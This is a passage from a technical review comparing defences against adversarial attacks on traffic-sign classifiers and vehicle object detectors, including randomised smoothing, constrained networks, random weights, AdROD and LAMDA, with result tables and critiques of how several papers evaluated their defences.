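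| Noisy copies | Lower limit on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

Using a thousand times as many copies makes the radius only two and a half times as large. The extra computing time is a serious problem in a car. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured 66.9 pictures per second for a small detector on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a compact computer for robots and vehicles. At that speed, 1,000 runs would take about 15 seconds, during which a car at 30 mph covers 200 metres. A small sign classifier would be faster, but it would still have to run 1,000 times instead of once.

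Smoothing also requires a network that can classify noisy images. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, added a form of smoothing to sign classifiers trained without adversarial inputs. On LISA, the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 fell from 99.3% to 27.6%, while a ResNet-34 lost almost nothing. On GTSRB, smoothing lowered accuracy under shadow attacks for three of four network designs. Designers usually train the network on noisy images before smoothing, which should avoid the worst of these losses.

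### The three approaches side by side

No published experiment seems to compare all three approaches under the same conditions, so the table combines two experiments that each compare two of them. The CIFAR-10 accuracies come from Chiron and colleagues, who used an attack with an l2 budget of 0.5. The times come from Massena and colleagues, who certified similar guarantees on Cityscapes street scenes with a capped network and, separately, with smoothing.

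| | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | Cap on amplification (L = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | None | Holds with a chosen confidence | Certain, if L is correct |
| Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 86.99% | – | 78.17% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | 61.88% | – | 51.80% |
| Extra work in training | Several attack steps per batch | Usually noisy training pictures | Keeping every layer within its cap |
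| Network runs per picture | 1 | Hundreds or more | 1 |
| Time per certified street scene | – | About 62 seconds | About 0.1 seconds |

For a car, smoothing is too slow unless the network is tiny or the software checks only a few images. The designer has to choose between the other two defences, one of which is more accurate, with and without an attack, while the other offers a proof that covers only very small changes.

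### What a constraint adds to adversarial training

Designers can also train a constrained network adversarially. To measure what the constraint adds, researchers need to adversarially train the same design with and without it. Lébé and colleagues came close to this comparison with their capped detector, which beat an uncapped one by up to 15 points against unfamiliar attacks. Pruning an adversarially trained network usually makes it somewhat less robust, and the results for Ca-PAT do not separate the effect of quantisation from that of its modified adversarial training.

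*OrthoCNN* (Bifis and Psarakis, 2025) makes a direct comparison. It uses a soft constraint that pushes filters towards removing the attacker's change while passing on the clean signal. The constraint relies on the null space of a weight matrix, which is the set of directions that the matrix maps to zero.

A matrix with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) discards the third input. Suppose an attack changes the clean signal (3, 4, 0) to (3.3, 4.4, 0.5), which is 1.1 times the clean signal plus (0, 0, 0.5). The matrix removes the added part and outputs (3.3, 4.4), compared with (3, 4) for the clean signal. Dividing each output by its length gives (0.6, 0.8) in both cases, so the attack has no effect on later layers.

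Training adds one penalty that rises when the weights respond to the attacker's change, and another that rises when part of the clean signal falls into the null space, the set of directions that the weights don't respond to. Neither penalty guarantees that a new attack will fall into the null space, and an attacker who knows the weights can try to avoid it.

Bifis and Psarakis applied the penalties to two layers of a small network. They tested it on MNIST with an l∞ budget of 75/255, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothes, with a budget of 8/255. Each pair of figures gives the accuracy with adversarial training alone, then with the constraint added.

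| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.30% / 99.33% | 90.16% / 90.40% |
| PGD | 95.81% / 96.96% | 81.20% / 83.62% |
| Self-adjusting PGD | 92.03% / 98.26% | 82.80% / 88.12% |
| FAB | 94.42% / 98.95% | 82.64% / 90.24% |
| Square Attack | 97.32% / 98.45% | 87.06% / 90.38% |

The constrained network was more accurate in every row, but the largest gains are suspicious. Self-adjusting PGD should do at least as much damage as plain PGD, yet the constrained network was more accurate under it than under plain PGD on both datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, FAB lowered the constrained network's accuracy by only 0.16 points. These attacks were probably failing, which is a sign of gradient masking. Judging each network by the most damaging of the twelve attacks reduces the gain to just under 5 points on MNIST and 2.4 points on Fashion-MNIST. Even these smaller gains need to be confirmed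 with an attack designed for the constraint and with harder images.

Weight decay is a simpler addition. Pham, Ho and Doan (2025), in *Regularized Adversarial Training for Robust CNN Image Classification*, combined it with adversarial training by minimising

loss on clean pictures + loss on attacked pictures + 0.005 · (sum of squared weights)

They also trained a version on four attacks at once, with a penalty on either the weights or the gradient. The table shows their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. FGSM, PGD and BIM had an l∞ budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. BIM is PGD without the random starting point.

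| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training and weight decay | Training on four attacks and a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.13% | 87.81% | 83.75% |
| FGSM | 61.25% | 18.44% | 41.56% |
| PGD | 43.75% | 87.50% | 83.75% |
| BIM | 47.82% | 0.00% | 21.25% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 84.11% | 0.00% | 68.75% |

Pham and colleagues present the 87.50% accuracy under PGD as strong robustness. But BIM is nearly the same attack and fooled the network on every picture, so their PGD attack must have gone wrong. The first column also suggests this, since ordinary networks normally keep almost no accuracy at a third of this budget. A second table in the paper gives 91.50% for the network with weight decay under the Carlini–Wagner attack, while the first table gives 0%.

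The defended networks' accuracies are all multiples of 1/320, which suggests that the test used only 320 pictures. Pham and colleagues also judged defences by how far an attack lowered accuracy. By that measure, a ResNet-50 trained with a gradient penalty was perfect, although its accuracy was 9.38% with and without an attack, about the same as guessing. Above all, they did not train a network with the same attacks but without weight decay, so the experiment cannot show what weight decay contributed.

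### Random weights and why they are hard to test

Ma, Dong and Xu, in *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, reported a much larger gain in 2023. They added random weights to an adversarially trained network and multiplied the signals entering one layer by them:

W = μ + σ · δ

The network draws each δ at random from a bell curve every time it runs, and training sets the curve's average μ and spread σ. The constraint keeps the total spread above a minimum, so that the gradient changes from run to run, and below a maximum, so that the randomness does not ruin accuracy on clean images. This restricts how much the weights vary but does not limit their size.

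The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. PGD and AutoAttack used a budget of 8/255, while DeepFool has no fixed budget.

| Network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 81.84% | 52.16% | 47.69% | 0.35% |
| Random weights, no limit on the spread | 83.64% | 54.59% | 54.99% | 78.39% |
| Random weights, fixed spread | 82.62% | 67.75% | 72.03% | 81.25% |
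| Random weights, spread learned within limits | 83.69% | 69.48% | 73.56% | 82.45% |

When the spread was unconstrained, training shrank it almost to zero and most of the gain under PGD disappeared. The constraint matters to this defence only because it stops training from removing the randomness. This result does not settle whether the randomness itself protects the network.

In the test, the attacker computes a change to the picture using one draw of the weights, and the network then classifies the altered picture with a new draw. Averaging the gradient over many draws, as Popovic and colleagues did with another noisy network, would correct for this. Ma and colleagues include no such attack in their main results. They did extend PGD to 100 steps, and accuracy stayed near 69%, but their procedure keeps the same draw throughout the attack, so the extra steps do not account for the new draw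 used in classification.

Two of the columns suggest that the apparent gain is inflated. Accuracy should be lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, but it is higher. DeepFool stops as soon as a picture crosses the decision boundary, so a new random draw, which moves the boundary slightly, can put the picture back on the correct side. That would explain why accuracy under DeepFool rises from 0.35% to 78.39% even in the network whose randomness had almost vanished.

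Randomness also means that the same picture can fool the network on one draw of the weights and not on another. Suppose an altered sign fools the network in 30% of draws. A test with one draw would count it as robust 70% of the time. But if a car's camera captures the sign in ten frames and the network draws new weights for each, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 97%. A useful test would therefore classify each picture many times and report how often the network gets it wrong.

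### AdROD: a new detector for every frame

AdROD also relies on randomness, but its designers tested it on roads. For every frame, a generator turns random numbers into small updates to an existing detector's weights to produce ten different detectors. Each receives the frame with its pixels shuffled differently within 4 × 4 blocks. A patch that hides a stop sign from one detector may not hide it from others, so the software looks for objects on which they disagree.

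The updates obey a strict rule. The generator produces two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to the original weights:

new weights = original weights + B · A

Each thin matrix has only four rows or columns, so their product can contain at most four independent patterns, which means its rank is at most 4. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 128 outputs, the generator produces 8,704 numbers instead of 262,144. The rank limit constrains the update, not the finished weights, which may be as large or as sensitive as before. Wu and colleagues introduced the limit mainly to save memory. They found that higher ranks reduced robustness but did not establish why.

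The random weights give little protection on their own. In a test of patches on stop signs, they lowered the attack's success from 70.5% to 61.3%. Shuffling the pixels lowered it to 49.8%, and using both lowered it to 19.5%.

The next table compares AdROD with adversarial training against patches on stop signs. It shows how often digitally added patches succeeded.

| Patch | No defence | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD |
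|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker pattern on a stop sign | 70.1% | 15.3% | 18.0% |
| Rectangle on a person | 68.5% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
| Wide patch by a traffic light | 72.9% | 48.3% | 20.2% |
| Patch in a fixed position on a car | 91.3% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

The adversarially trained detector did slightly better than AdROD on the attack used in its training, but much worse on the others. AdROD was trained only on ordinary pictures. Without an attack, its detection score of 0.541 was about the same as those of the adversarially trained detector (0.539) and the original detector (0.562).

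On a private road, a printed patch hid a stop sign from the original detector in every frame between 8 and 4 metres away. With AdROD running continuously, the patch succeeded in 2.5% of frames over the whole approach from 20 metres. The gain was smaller in a separate test with another team's camera in a car travelling at 20 km/h, where AdROD reduced the success rates of two patches from 75.9% to 31.0% and from 71.9% to 21.9%.

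Wu and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack in which the attacker knew everything except the random numbers. With patches built against two generated detectors at a time, it raised the success rate on stop signs only from 19.5% to 25.7%. Using ten detectors should represent the defence better, but success fell to between 15% and 18%. Success against the original, undefended detector also fell, from about 62% to between 22% and 33%. This suggests that the attacker's search was failing to find good patches, so a more careful search might do better.

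Continuous protection cuts the Jetson's speed to 5.4 frames per second. A second version runs the extra detectors only after a tracked object vanishes for three frames. It runs at close to full speed when nothing is wrong and averages 13.9 frames per second under attack. In simulated drives at 40 km/h, the continuous version never missed a stop sign, while the faster one occasionally did. Neither version deals with phantom signs.

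### Teaching sign classifiers with descriptions

MohajerAnsari and colleagues' method, LAMDA, guides training with vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text. It doesn't constrain the weights or use adversarial inputs. One model writes descriptions of each sign, such as a red octagon with the word "stop", and a text encoder turns them into lists of numbers. During training, an extra loss pulls the classifier's features for a picture towards the description of its class. Another loss uses the similarity between class names, so confusing two speed limits counts as a smaller error than confusing a speed limit with a stop sign. After training, the designer discards the text and keeps an ordinary classifier that runs as fast as before.

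The table shows accuracy before and after adding LAMDA. The light attack imitates effects such as sunlight, headlights and reflections.

| Test | GTSRB, ResNet-18 | LISA, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.01% / 99.99% | 98.56% / 99.44% |
| Light | 75.77% / 79.41% | 42.27% / 55.48% |
| Shadow | 61.38% / 73.88% | 58.36% / 64.81% |
| Stickers | 50.43% / 54.78% | 56.75% / 64.64% |

The largest gain on LISA was 13.2 points, under light attacks. On GTSRB, some of the improvement may reflect a better classifier, because clean accuracy also rose by 4 points. That cannot explain much of the gain on LISA, where clean accuracy rose by less than a point. The meaning of the descriptions also seems to matter. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues replaced them with irrelevant content, accuracy under shadow attacks on GTSRB fell 6.4 points below that of the original network.

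These are transfer attacks, built against two other sign classifiers and never adjusted to the networks under test. MohajerAnsari and colleagues left direct attacks to future work and did not compare LAMDA with adversarial training. In a small physical test, they stuck printed bars on a real speed-limit sign and photographed it from four distances. Four classifiers with ordinary training read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the LAMDA versions did so in 12. The result is promising for a method that adds no computation at run time, but an attacker with the classifier's weights could still defeat it.
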